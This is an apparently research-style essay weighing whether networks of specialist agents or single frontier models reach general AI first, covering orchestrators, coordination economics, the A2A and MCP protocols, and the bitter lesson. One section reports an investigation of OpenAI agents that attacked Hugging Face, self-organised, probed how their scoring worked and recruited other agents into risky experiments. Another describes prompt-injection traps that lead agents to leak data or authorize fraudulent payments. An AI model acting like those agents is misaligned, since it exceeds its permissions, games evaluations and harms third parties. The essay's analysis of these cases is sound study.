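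Fixed rules can also combine results when the possible answers are known in advance. *ORCH* (2026) describes an orchestrator that follows a fixed procedure to collect analyses from several models and merge them into one answer. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 73.3%, while its three member models scored between 46.0% and 56.0%. A majority vote among the three scored only 51.3%, so the gain probably came from the procedure, not just from having three models. But a multiple-choice exam removes much of an orchestrator's work, such as finding out what the questioner wants and deciding what a complete answer would contain.

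Monitoring and checking become harder once the work has no fixed end. Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions: when to start an agent, whom to give the work to, how agents communicate, how to merge their results and when to stop. None of the training methods in Zhang's survey explicitly taught an agent to decide when to stop. That decision depends on judging whether the result is good enough, the ability that must be general if the objection is right.

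### A coordination layer over pattern-matching models

One proposal for reaching AGI gives coordination most of the credit. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that language models supply an enormous store of learned patterns but lack a slower, deliberate layer that puts the patterns to use. The layer has four levels:

1. Anchoring, which selects the patterns relevant to a task.
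2. Verification, which tests whether the reasoning supports the answer.
3. Persistence, which records earlier commitments and contradictions.
4. Governance, which coordinates agents and decides when to assert, revise or refuse an answer.

Chang's example of anchoring is a prompt with two sums in which the minus sign means plus (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7). Every frontier model in the experiment then answered 11 to 8 − 3. Chang gives each candidate rule a score,

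S = ρ − d − γ log k

where ρ is how strongly the examples point to the rule, d is how unstable the model's answer is under small changes, k is the number of examples, and γ sets the cost of adding more. The model follows the new rule when its score exceeds that of the rule it learned in training. More examples help at first, but eventually cost more than they add.

Chang also argues that better models won't acquire this layer on their own. The evidence includes a rise in sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's pressure, as OpenAI developed its GPT-5 series. The rate for GPT-5.1 was 11.4%. If Chang is right, coordination is a separate ability that developers could add to models that are not yet general, which would help the patchwork case. But Chang's layer is a designed control system, and a developer could put one around a single model as easily as around a network of specialists.

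The four levels also differ in how much intelligence they need. Persistence can be fairly simple software, like the memory features that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Governance includes deciding when an answer is good enough, so the same objection applies to it as to any other orchestrator.

### Small models that direct larger ones

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained a small language model to direct larger ones.

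*ToolOrchestra* (2025) trained an 8B orchestrator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers, low cost, and use of the tools the user preferred. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the orchestrator and the models and tools it called scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and were 2.5 times as efficient.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7B model, the Conductor, to write instructions to frontier models in ordinary language. The Conductor also decides whether each agent receives the earlier agents' results. In one variation, it chose exactly which earlier results each agent received. It learned to arrange agents in chains and trees, but the extra control didn't improve its performance significantly.

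The small model's task can be even narrower. In *TRINITY* (2025), the orchestrator only picks a model and assigns it a role. On programming problems, its choices narrowed during training to three commercial models. Using those three, it solved 86.2% of the problems in a recent version of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and substantially outperformed each model it directed. Its score rose from 82.3% to 86.3% when the researchers allowed six turns of collaboration instead of two, so it was doing more than choosing the best model once.

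Two other designs separate skill at orchestration from the skill of the workers. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator, rewarding it for success, low cost and plans that the workers can carry out. *COLLATOR* (2026) trains a 7B orchestrator to choose a 7B, 14B or 32B model for each agent in a team, so the orchestrator is no larger than any of its workers.

These results answer part of the objection by showing that the orchestrator can be less capable than the models it directs, but they don't show that it can be narrow. A 7B language model can discuss most school subjects, though it makes more mistakes than a large one. Exam questions also let the orchestrator avoid some hard work, since it can pass a chemistry question whole to a strong model without understanding the chemistry. The patchwork hypothesis allows the strong model to supply the intelligence, but the network adds little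 if that model could have answered alone.

The hypothesis is also about what comes first, so it matters where the small orchestrators got their skill. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) trained an 8B model by rewarding decisions that matched high-quality recorded examples. If a stronger, more general model produces such examples, it had the skill before the small one learned it. ToolOrchestra avoids this problem by training on results alone.

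### Swapping the orchestrator and the workers

A more direct test replaces one part of a team and leaves the other unchanged. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, built an orchestrator that can only create a sub-agent or finish the job, so it can't search the web or run code itself. It chooses each sub-agent's instructions, background information, tools and model.

They tested it on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical research questions that may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The table gives the share of questions each arrangement answered correctly on its first attempt.

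| Orchestrator | Workers | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one agent in a simple loop) | Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1% | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.5% | $0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9% | $0.14 |
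| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini | 67.3% | $0.28 |

An untrained 8B orchestrator did better than a worker in a simple loop, but that is a weak baseline. In OpenHands, a better-developed harness, Gemini 3 Flash answered 66.1% of the questions correctly by itself. The untrained orchestrator got 15 fewer right than that, and the trained one got only four more.

Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples of orchestration by Gemini 3 Flash, so the small model copied its skill from a more capable one. Training closed half the gap between the weak orchestrator and the strong one. The trained model also made 56% more attempts, so part of its improvement may have come from persistence and spending rather than better plans.

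Gemini 3 Flash directing DeepSeek workers answered 112 questions at $0.14 each, while the trained 8B model directing Gemini workers answered 113 at $0.68 each. This favours the objection, since it suggests that a buyer should put the more capable model in charge. But DeepSeek is far closer to Gemini in ability than an 8B model is, so the experiment doesn't show which role matters more.

The orchestrator matters partly because it chooses what information each worker receives. In a smaller experiment with 50 questions, workers scored 86% with only instructions, 84% with the whole history of the job, and 96% when the orchestrator selected the relevant parts of that history. To make that selection, the orchestrator has to understand what each worker needs.

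In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the sizes of the orchestrator and its workers, all Qwen3 models. The orchestrators had 8 or 32 billion parameters, and the workers, which searched the web, ran code or read files, had between 1.7 and 32 billion. When an 8B orchestrator reasoned step by step before acting, the size of its workers made almost no difference to the system's score on GAIA, which was 23.0% with 1.7B workers, 23.0% with 8B and 23.6% with 32B. Without that reasoning, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%.

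Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner, not the workers, limits such systems. Their figures support only the narrower conclusion that careful planning mattered more than the planner's size. With 8B workers and reasoning switched on in both roles, the 32B planner scored 21.2% and the 8B planner scored 24.8%. The workers' jobs also left little room for a stronger model to help. Every system failed at least three-quarters of the questions, so the result may not hold for teams that are close to general ability.

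Both studies find that poor orchestration wastes good workers. Neither tests an orchestrator without broad language skills, so they can't show that a narrow system could do the job.

### Markets and firms without a general mind at the centre

Perhaps a network needs no coordinator. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described what happens when a source of tin disappears. The price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it, though few know why. Each responds only to the price, and together they make an adjustment that nobody planned. Tomašev and colleagues also cite dispersed knowledge in their economic case for networks of agents.

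Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist alongside markets because finding prices and negotiating contracts is costly. It can be cheaper to employ someone and tell them what to do. A firm grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing outside. Managers don't need to master every employee's trade.

These examples show that a large group can be coordinated without anyone understanding the whole. They are weaker as analogies for narrow agents, because the members of markets and firms are generally intelligent people. Hayek's manufacturers need no generally intelligent coordinator, but they understand their own factories well enough to decide whether to use less tin, switch to another metal or raise their prices.

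Narrow programs can respond sensibly to prices too, as automated trading systems do. The harder, earlier step is turning a need into something others can sell. The cheese company could get a shipping quote and a demand forecast from a market, but its owner would not learn that the decision depends on refrigeration unless a seller understood the business well enough to mention it.

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) tested a market-like system in which agents learned to bid for work, with no central orchestrator to assign it. Their task was to craft an iron pickaxe in a simulated world. Across 32 random starting conditions, they earned an average reward of 41.5, compared with 25.4 for the best of three other ways of coordinating the same agents. They needed training in both bidding and acting to do well. This is good evidence that routing work on a fixed task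 doesn't require a central orchestrator. However, the goal was the same every time, so the agents didn't have to work out what anyone wanted.

### What a coordinator with no other skill is worth

In the economic model by Imas and colleagues, mixing coders and writers raises a firm's competence from 1.8 to 5. The model also treats coordination as separate from every other ability. Its two coordinators score 1 at both coding and writing, which makes them the least skilled workers in the economy, but they score 0.97 on coordination, compared with 0.75 for coders and writers.

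Output per person depends on the firm's competence L, its number of workers m and its average coordination score c:

output per person = L × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the output lost to coordination, which grows with the firm unless c is at least 1. Output per person peaks when m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1. For coders and writers, with c at 0.75, the best size is six.

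The model's economy starts with six coders and six writers. The last row of the table applies the same formula to a case that Imas and colleagues don't include, in which the two newcomers have the coordinators' weak skills but coordinate no better than anyone else.

| Workers | Competence | Average coordination | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders and writers in separate firms of six | 1.8 | 0.75 | 5.0 | 59.5 |
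| Two mixed firms of six | 5.0 | 0.75 | 13.8 | 165.3 |
| Two mixed firms of seven, each with one coordinator | 4.4 | 0.78 | 13.0 | 182.0 |
| Two mixed firms of seven, each with one ordinary newcomer | 4.4 | 0.75 | 12.2 | 170.5 |

Mixing the specialists nearly triples output. Adding the coordinators raises it by 16.7, but output per person falls because they do little coding or writing. About 5 of that 16.7 would have come from any two extra people, and the rest comes from better coordination. By the same formula, adding one more coder and one more writer would have raised output to about 190. Adding coordinators makes sense in this example because coders and writers are in short supply.

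Copies of one model gain nothing from mixing. A thousand copies that each score 9 at coding and 1 at writing have the same averages as one copy, so their competence remains 1.8. Adding a model with the opposite strengths raises their combined competence. The example therefore favours a network of specialists over copies of one model, as long as no single model is good at both skills.

Copies can still gain from dividing the work, and better coordination lets them do so in larger groups. The best group size rises from six at a coordination score of 0.75 to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, output per copy grows without limit as the group grows. Imas and colleagues suggest that copies may coordinate better than people because they can pass along their complete working state and share one objective. Whether AI will score above 1 is, in their view, an open empirical question. If it did, a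 swarm of copies could overtake a team of specialists even though the copies all have the same skills.

The example shows what a coordinator without other skills would be worth if one existed, but not that an AI system could have a score of 0.97 for coordination and 1 for everything else. Imas and colleagues assume that coordination is separate from other skills and represent it only by its effect on output. Nobody in their model interprets a request or checks a result. The human coordinators are also more capable than their scores indicate. A person who codes and writes badly can still understand a colleague's explanation, notice a misunderstanding and remember who promised what.

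### A hierarchy that nobody planned

OpenAI's agents coordinated without an appointed orchestrator when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board to reconstruct how the group worked. Many of the agents had received impossible test tasks, so they shared an interest in finding out how their work would be scored.

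About ten hours after the board began, one agent joined and started assigning work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents split up their assignments and passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Agents with the same task formed teams, and some agents became recruiters, persuading agents with little budget left to run experiments that might make those agents fail their own tasks.

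The agents also developed rules. They marked shared resources with an owner and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering. Once, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate with a copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate.

Some conventions spread without anyone imposing them. An agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the board had become too cluttered to read. Others copied the second mailbox, and the investigators eventually counted more than 19,000 messages using the system. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages with cryptographic keys.

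Coordination often failed too. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Wijk and colleagues still think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

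The incident is good evidence that a hierarchy can form without a designer, but poor evidence that the coordinator can be narrow. About 95% of the agents were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol. Every agent could write code, read a research paper, negotiate and judge another agent's plan, so almost any of them could have been the coordinator.

Training probably contributed as well. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents distracted them. Without that training, a thousand agents that could each do only one kind of work might never have produced a coordinator.

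## Checking what shared agent protocols add

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could organize themselves partly because OpenAI ran all of them and they shared a message board. Agents with different owners have no such board, so to cooperate they need agent protocols, which are shared standards for finding one another, describing a job and returning the result. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Google created Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another. Tomašev and colleagues call these protocols a "critical enabler" of patchwork AGI, and think the spread of such standards may do as much to produce general capability as improvements in the agents' own skills.

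### One request from discovery to result

Suppose the owner of the cheese company asks a general-purpose assistant what it would cost to ship a refrigerated pallet to Osaka. A freight company has an agent that sells shipments, but the assistant has never dealt with it. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* how the current version of A2A, final since March 2026, handles this kind of delegation.

The assistant first fetches the freight agent's card, a short file at a fixed place on the freight company's web domain. The card gives the agent's name, owner, skills and login requirements, and lists any extras it offers, such as live progress updates. It also lists the connections the agent accepts, in order of preference. The assistant takes the first one it can use and states its protocol version with every request. The freight agent treats a request with no version as the older version 0.3. If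 the two sides have no version in common, the request fails.

The assistant then sends a message with the pallet's size, weight and destination. The freight agent may answer a quick question directly. For a longer job, it opens a task, which has an ID and a state that moves from "submitted" to "working". If the message left out the storage temperature, the freight agent changes the state to "input required" and waits until the assistant replies, under the same ID, that the cheese has to stay at 4°C.

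To work out the import duty, the freight agent uses a customs database that its owner has connected through MCP. In MCP, a server offers tools, and the host (the application that contains the model) runs a separate client for each server. The client requests a list of the server's tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally lists the inputs the tool accepts. The model reads the list and picks a duty calculator, and the client sends the call with the product code and country filled in. The server returns the duty or, if the code is invalid, an explanation that the model can use to correct the call and try again.

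The client and server also each need to know which optional features the other supports. Since the July 2026 version, every MCP request carries the client's protocol version, identity and features, and the client can ask for the server's features beforehand. Older versions began with a handshake and kept a session open. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, which makes busy servers easier to run (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but the model has more to keep track of. If a tool opens a shopping basket, the server returns the basket's ID, and the model has to include that ID in every later call.

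Finally, the freight agent attaches the quote to the task as an artifact, A2A's term for finished work, and changes the state to "completed". The assistant can check the task from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address where the freight agent sends a notification.

The assistant never learns about the customs database because A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The assistant sees the card, the task and its states, but not the model, memory, tools or plan behind them. This lets a company sell an agent's work without revealing how the agent does it. But "completed" means only that the freight agent has reported the job finished, so the assistant still has to check that the price includes refrigeration.

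### Who governs the protocols and who uses them

The Agentic AI Foundation, which began in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after publishing it, and IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. Common protocols are meant to spare businesses from building a custom connection between every pair of products, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organizations in October. MCP's core maintainers, who help decide which proposals enter the specification, plan to publish a new version every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027, according to a November post by Model Context Protocol (2026).

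Adoption figures are much stronger for MCP than for A2A. In July, the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, which developers use to build clients and servers. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same kit each time they rebuild a program.

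Counts of actual calls are more informative. ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域* (2026), a Japanese trade report, says that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. That is very fast growth, though we can't tell from a ratio how many calls there were. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, told the MCP project that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

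Most public figures on A2A adoption are counts of supporters. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organizations and mentions production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes A2A as moving from early adoption towards becoming a core part of AI systems. Both organizations promote the protocol, and a count of supporters doesn't show how many tasks agents delegate to one another. The best evidence of adoption is therefore for agents calling tools, but the patchwork hypothesis depends more on agents working with other agents.

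### The argument from cheaper connections

Tomašev and colleagues argue that standards make agents easier to connect, that easier connections make the network denser, and that a denser network is more capable as a whole.

A shared protocol reduces the number of connectors that developers have to build. Without one, connecting each of 50 agents to each of 200 tools takes 50 × 200 = 10,000 custom connectors. With one, each agent and each tool needs a single adapter, for a total of 50 + 200 = 250. Adding another tool then takes one adapter instead of 50 connectors.

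The saving is this large only if every agent needs every tool. If each agent needed just five tools, developers would write 250 connectors without a standard and 250 adapters with one. Even then, the standard would let an agent try a sixth tool with almost no extra work, so the network can become denser without anyone planning it.

Adapters also need upkeep. Ghumare, who wrote an early comparison of A2A with MCP, says that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong in its details. The July version of MCP requires changes to some existing software. Even if developers had to revise all 250 adapters twice a year, those 500 revisions would be far less work than maintaining 10,000 connectors.

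Standards also don't yet cover every kind of connection. In November 2026, the MCP project was still drafting a common way to transfer files. Until it finishes, developers who want an agent to save a PDF to cloud storage have to work out their own method.

So the first step holds, though some friction remains. The third step is harder to defend. Tomašev and colleagues write that, given enough computing power, collective intelligence "may scale as a function of agent population size and interaction density". They don't measure how steeply it rises. A connection is also useful only if the agents at both ends can do something with it.

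### From possible pairs to useful pairs

A group of n agents has n(n − 1) / 2 possible pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. But two agents can work together only if one can find the other, trust it, and pay for its work, and if both mean the same thing by the same words.

The table allows for this in two simple ways. The third column assumes that each of the four conditions holds for half the pairs, independently of the others, so that one pair in sixteen is useful. The last column assumes that each agent can manage only five partners, because dealing with them uses up its time and computing budget.

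| Agents | Possible pairs | One pair in sixteen | Five partners per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 77 | 125 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 309 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 31,219 | 2,500 |

The network-effects argument holds if a fixed share of agent pairs is useful, because the number of useful pairs then grows with the square of the number of agents. If instead each agent has a fixed number of useful partners, a network ten times as large has only ten times as many useful pairs. The equal-budget experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that the second assumption fits today's agents better, since teams with a fixed budget had to use part of it on messages. But the experiments used small teams inside one system, and nobody has measured this across an open network.

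Finding a partner is harder than the agent card makes it look. An agent that already knows the freight company's domain can look up what its agent does. An agent that wants any shipper able to refrigerate a pallet needs a registry, a search service or a list from its owner. It then relies on descriptions written by sellers, and Ghumare considers the examples in an agent card closer to product copy than to documentation. Poor wording can cause the discovery failures described in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*

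Tool lists have a similar problem, since a model has to read them. If each entry takes 150 tokens, 200 tools take up 30,000 tokens before any work starts, and 10,000 tools would take 1.5 million. Tool names can also be ambiguous, because two servers may both offer a tool called "search", and MCP doesn't guarantee that the servers themselves have different names.

Supporters of open networks admit that this work is unfinished. World Wide Agentic Web's *The Open Agentic Web Challenge* (2026), a November press release for a developers' contest, describes the infrastructure for finding agents, establishing trust and exchanging value as "still taking shape". It adds that personal agents mostly stay on the platforms where companies built them. If that is right, many of the possible pairs in the table can't exchange messages.

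Trust takes work to establish because connecting to a useful agent also means connecting to whoever controls it. A tool described as read-only could delete files. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to distrust such labels unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. If the owner takes ten seconds to approve each call, a job with 1,000 calls needs almost three hours of their attention. Tomašev and colleagues expect human checks to become infeasible at high volumes.

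Developers told the MCP project that they spend most of their integration time on authorization. The July version fixes a flaw that let a client confuse one login service with another, and it requires clients to use each credential only with the service that issued it. A2A has comparable rules. For example, a freight agent should refuse to send notifications to private network addresses, because an attacker could otherwise use the agent to reach machines inside the freight company's network.

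Secure logins don't protect an agent from what it reads. Tomašev and colleagues describe traps in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or shared database. An agent that fetches the page may treat the text as trustworthy and leak its owner's data or authorize a fraudulent payment. In a network of specialists, one deceived agent can pass the instructions on to others.

These rules and repairs show which attacks developers expect, but not how often attacks succeed. Some of the Hugging Face agents began signing messages to guard against impersonation even though they all shared an owner.

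Shared meaning is the condition that protocols help with least. A schema can confirm that a weather tool returned a number for temperature, but not that the receiving program understands the unit. One example in the MCP specification returns 72°F as text, and another returns the number 22.5, with a description that gives the unit as Celsius. A program that ignored the description and read 22.5 as Fahrenheit would pass the schema check and report a hard frost on a mild day. Language models usually read descriptions well, so this error is avoidable, but phrases like "delivery by Friday" or "a complete quote" can also be misread, with no description to settle what they mean. Cemri and colleagues showed that such misunderstandings already occur in teams that share a workspace.

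A2A standardizes the card, the message, the task and the artifact, but not prices or payments, so agents that trade need another system for those. Deciding whether the seller has earned the money is harder. Tomašev and colleagues propose that sellers of high-stakes work put down a deposit and that an AI judge compare the result with the contract, since ordinary contract software can't tell a good market analysis from a bad one. The judge could be wrong or manipulated, so they want independent bodies to provide and test it.

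The proposals also face a pricing problem, because safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents can undercut careful ones. The suggested remedy is safety certificates that let careful agents charge more.

For small jobs, these costs may outweigh the benefit. If a specialist can translate a delivery note for one cent less than the assistant can, but checking the translation costs two cents, the assistant should do the translation itself. Coase used the same reasoning to explain why firms exist. Applied to agents, it means that a cheap connection doesn't always lead to a trade.

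A pair of agents can be useful without extending what the network can do. If 1,000 agents all run on four underlying models, they form 499,500 pairs but only six pairs of different models. The number of connections is therefore a poor measure of the number of distinct abilities, although the agents may still have different tools, data and permissions, which can matter a great deal.

### Why reorganization delays the gains

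Tomašev and colleagues don't expect the network to become dense as soon as standards exist. They borrow the "productivity J-curve" from economists who studied the spread of earlier technologies such as electricity and computers. Firms that adopt a major technology first have to reorganize their work and build whatever else it needs. Measured productivity drops while they do this and later rises above its old level, so a graph of it looks like the letter J.

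Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 units a month. For a year, ten of them stop producing and redesign the work around agents, so output falls to 90 units a month and the firm loses 120 units in total. If the new arrangement then raises output to 130, the firm makes up the loss in four months and gains 30 units a month after that. In the first year's statistics, the agents would appear to have made the firm less productive, although the ten people were building something valuable.

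The J-curve is a reasonable answer to anyone who takes weak productivity figures as proof that networks of agents don't work, but it gives less support to the claim that networks will become general first. A laboratory can test a new model as soon as training ends, before any firm has reorganized around it. Nobody can test a patchwork of many companies' agents until those companies have connected the agents and given them real permissions. Slow reorganization therefore delays the creation of the patchwork, but only the use of a single generalist. A laboratory could avoid the delay by assembling its own network of specialists to test, though that network, unlike the patchwork, would have a designer.

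The J-curve could also end abruptly. Once many firms have reorganized, their agents could quickly connect to one another through standards already in place. Safeguards might then lag behind, as Tomašev and colleagues warn.

### Contact without cooperation on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in early 2026, is a natural place to look for effects of density. Agents post messages and reply to one another, so contact takes almost no effort. If density by itself raised collective capability, agents on such a site should become able to do things together that they could not do apart.

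The numbers of accounts, posts and replies can't show whether that happens. An agent may reply to a post about debugging without getting better at it, and a person may have told it what to post. It would be evidence of skill-sharing if an agent passed a task that it had failed before reading another agent's advice. It would be evidence of cooperation if several agents together finished a task that the best of them couldn't finish alone with the same budget. By this standard, the private board in the Hugging Face incident is more informative than a public forum, because investigators could trace the agents' work through their transcripts.

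### Whether the protocols favour either path

Even if connections raise capability, a single generalist can use them too. A frontier model can in principle use every tool that a specialist can reach through MCP, and an assistant built on that model can delegate through A2A. The protocols might then improve both specialist networks and single generalists without changing which reaches general AI first.

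The design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives this objection considerable support. According to its architecture documentation, the host handles complex orchestration, while each server does something specific and well defined. Servers can't read the whole conversation or see into one another, so only the host can combine what they provide. A host with one strong model and 200 simple servers is a generalist with tools. The growth in ChatGPT's tool calls probably reflects this arrangement more than a network of specialists, since users start with one company's general assistant.

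One small change in the July version points the other way. MCP's sampling feature lets a server request text from the host's model. The project now discourages new uses of sampling and may eventually remove it. A server that needs a language model will then have to use its own, and some developers may choose a specialized one.

A2A suits networks better, because it assumes that the agent at the other end has its own owner and keeps its methods private. It is most useful when that agent can do something the assistant isn't allowed to do, such as book space on a particular ship. But that agent may be no more skilled than the assistant, so a fair test would give the best single model the same access.

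The best reply to the neutrality objection is that standards help small sellers more than large ones. A frontier laboratory can afford to build 200 connectors, but a ten-person firm with an excellent freight agent can't afford fifty, one for each assistant its customers use. With a shared standard, it only has to write one adapter. Standards could therefore bring many specialists to market that would otherwise never find buyers, giving the network abilities that the laboratories had not thought worth training.

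The same adapter makes the small freight firm easy to replace. Once a general model can quote freight as well as the specialist, the cheese company's assistant can stop calling the freight agent without anyone rewriting software. The firm would then keep only the business that depends on something it owns, such as its contracts with shipping lines.

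## Checking whether single frontier models get there first

People who expect AGI to arrive as a single generalist think that general models will fairly quickly replace the small freight firm's agent and nearly everything that engineers assemble from specialists. They argue partly from the history of AI and partly from recent benchmark results. Both arguments concern composite systems, which combine several models, or many runs of one model, in a harness designed for a particular kind of work.

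### The bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He sees one pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a field into a program, which improves at once. Later its progress stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes it. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers plan around the computing power they have, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way forward, but much more power soon becomes available. He thinks search (trying many possibilities) and learning are the two methods that can use added power without limit.

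In chess, most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, once researchers combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and came to dominate the field over the following decades.

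Much of what engineers build into agent systems, such as the fixed roles and legal reasoning in a legal harness, resembles the hand-coded knowledge that, in Sutton's account, lost to general methods that used more computation. If that pattern holds, these built-in features will help for now but later hold the systems back.

The pattern is stronger evidence against hand-designed divisions of labour than against groups of agents. Running 30 agents on a problem and keeping the best answer is a form of search, and it improves with more computing power. A network that learned how to divide its own work would be using learning, which Sutton also favours.

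Sutton's examples are also weak evidence about timing. Chess programs built on human knowledge were the best available for years before search beat them, and in Go the same change took two decades longer. The patchwork hypothesis is about which kind of system becomes general first, so a hand-built network could confirm the hypothesis even if single models later outperformed the network.

### Noam Brown's case against harnesses and routers

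Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who called multi-agent behaviour hard to train, applied the bitter lesson to agents in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that "the ideal harness is no harness" and called harnesses a crutch that models will eventually do without.

Brown's main evidence is that reasoning models made earlier workarounds unnecessary. Engineers had built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning out of it. OpenAI's reasoning models could answer questions without those systems, and Brown said the systems in many ways made these models' results worse. He expects better models to replace today's harnesses in the same way. He also expects routers, which choose between models, to disappear because OpenAI wants to offer one unified model.

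He conceded that routers help now, that a company that gains from one should use it, and that there may always be reasons to route between different providers. He advised developers not to spend six months on something that a new model might make useless in the meantime. He had no objection to a tool that tells a model whether a chess move is legal. He also thought it was worthwhile for a company to train a model further on its own data, because that data won't be in the next general model and the company can use it again.

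Reasoning models are an example of absorption, in which a general model comes to do what a harness or specialist did first. But they are only one example, and Brown's employer sells the unified model he predicts. More than a year later, GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 still depended on memory features in a harness, although OpenAI had trained the model to use them.

Brown doesn't expect a solitary model to do everything, either. He pointed out that cavemen were anatomically the same as people today but did not come close to building a nuclear reactor. The difference is thousands of years of cooperation and competition among billions of people. He thinks AI systems could build up something similar, but he objects that researchers have usually relied on hand-made rules instead of training at scale.

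### Why Ethan Mollick changed his mind

In One Useful Thing, Mollick withdrew his forecast that people would have to design organizations of agents, and he described two earlier cases of the same mistake. Companies built complicated systems to feed models the right information, and then models learned to look for it themselves. People wrote chains of prompts that led a model through a task step by step, until newer models became better at planning the steps.

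OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem changed Mollick's mind. OpenAI gave groups of agents different problems, then moved the effort to Navier–Stokes when agents made progress on it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed the best ideas between groups, while the agents within each group decided for themselves what to tell one another. They sent about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or more than eight a second, far more than a human manager could have read. On a smaller scale, Codex started three agents when Mollick asked it to brainstorm ideas for an article, and thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

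He suggests that agents are easier to organize than people because much of management deals with human problems, such as private ambitions and reluctance to share information. He doesn't know how well agents that organize themselves would handle the long, dull work that fills most of an organization's time.

OpenAI's researchers found that agents trained as a team kept drifting into working alone, which is compatible with his account. Training a model to cooperate may be hard for the laboratory and still make cooperation nearly effortless for customers.

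Mollick's change of mind weakens the case for networks of specialists, because it suggests that the newest general model will itself be good at orchestration. But the system that impressed him ran thousands of agents on one advanced model, so that system doesn't show that a single instance is enough.

### How to measure the absorption lag

How quickly general models catch up is a question of dates. The absorption lag is the time between a composite system first reaching a score and a general model first matching it:

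lag(s) = G(s) − C(s)

C(s) is the date when a composite system first scored s or better on a benchmark, and G(s) is the date when a general model first did so. If a composite scores 60% on 1 March and a general model scores 63% on 1 June, the lag at 60% is three months. To measure it fairly, an examiner needs to:

- use the same version of the test for both, with the same number of attempts;
- use the same kind of date for both, such as the date of release or the date of the verified result;
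- record the cost per task, because matching a score at fifty times the price is a weaker form of absorption;
- keep a record of lags that haven't ended.

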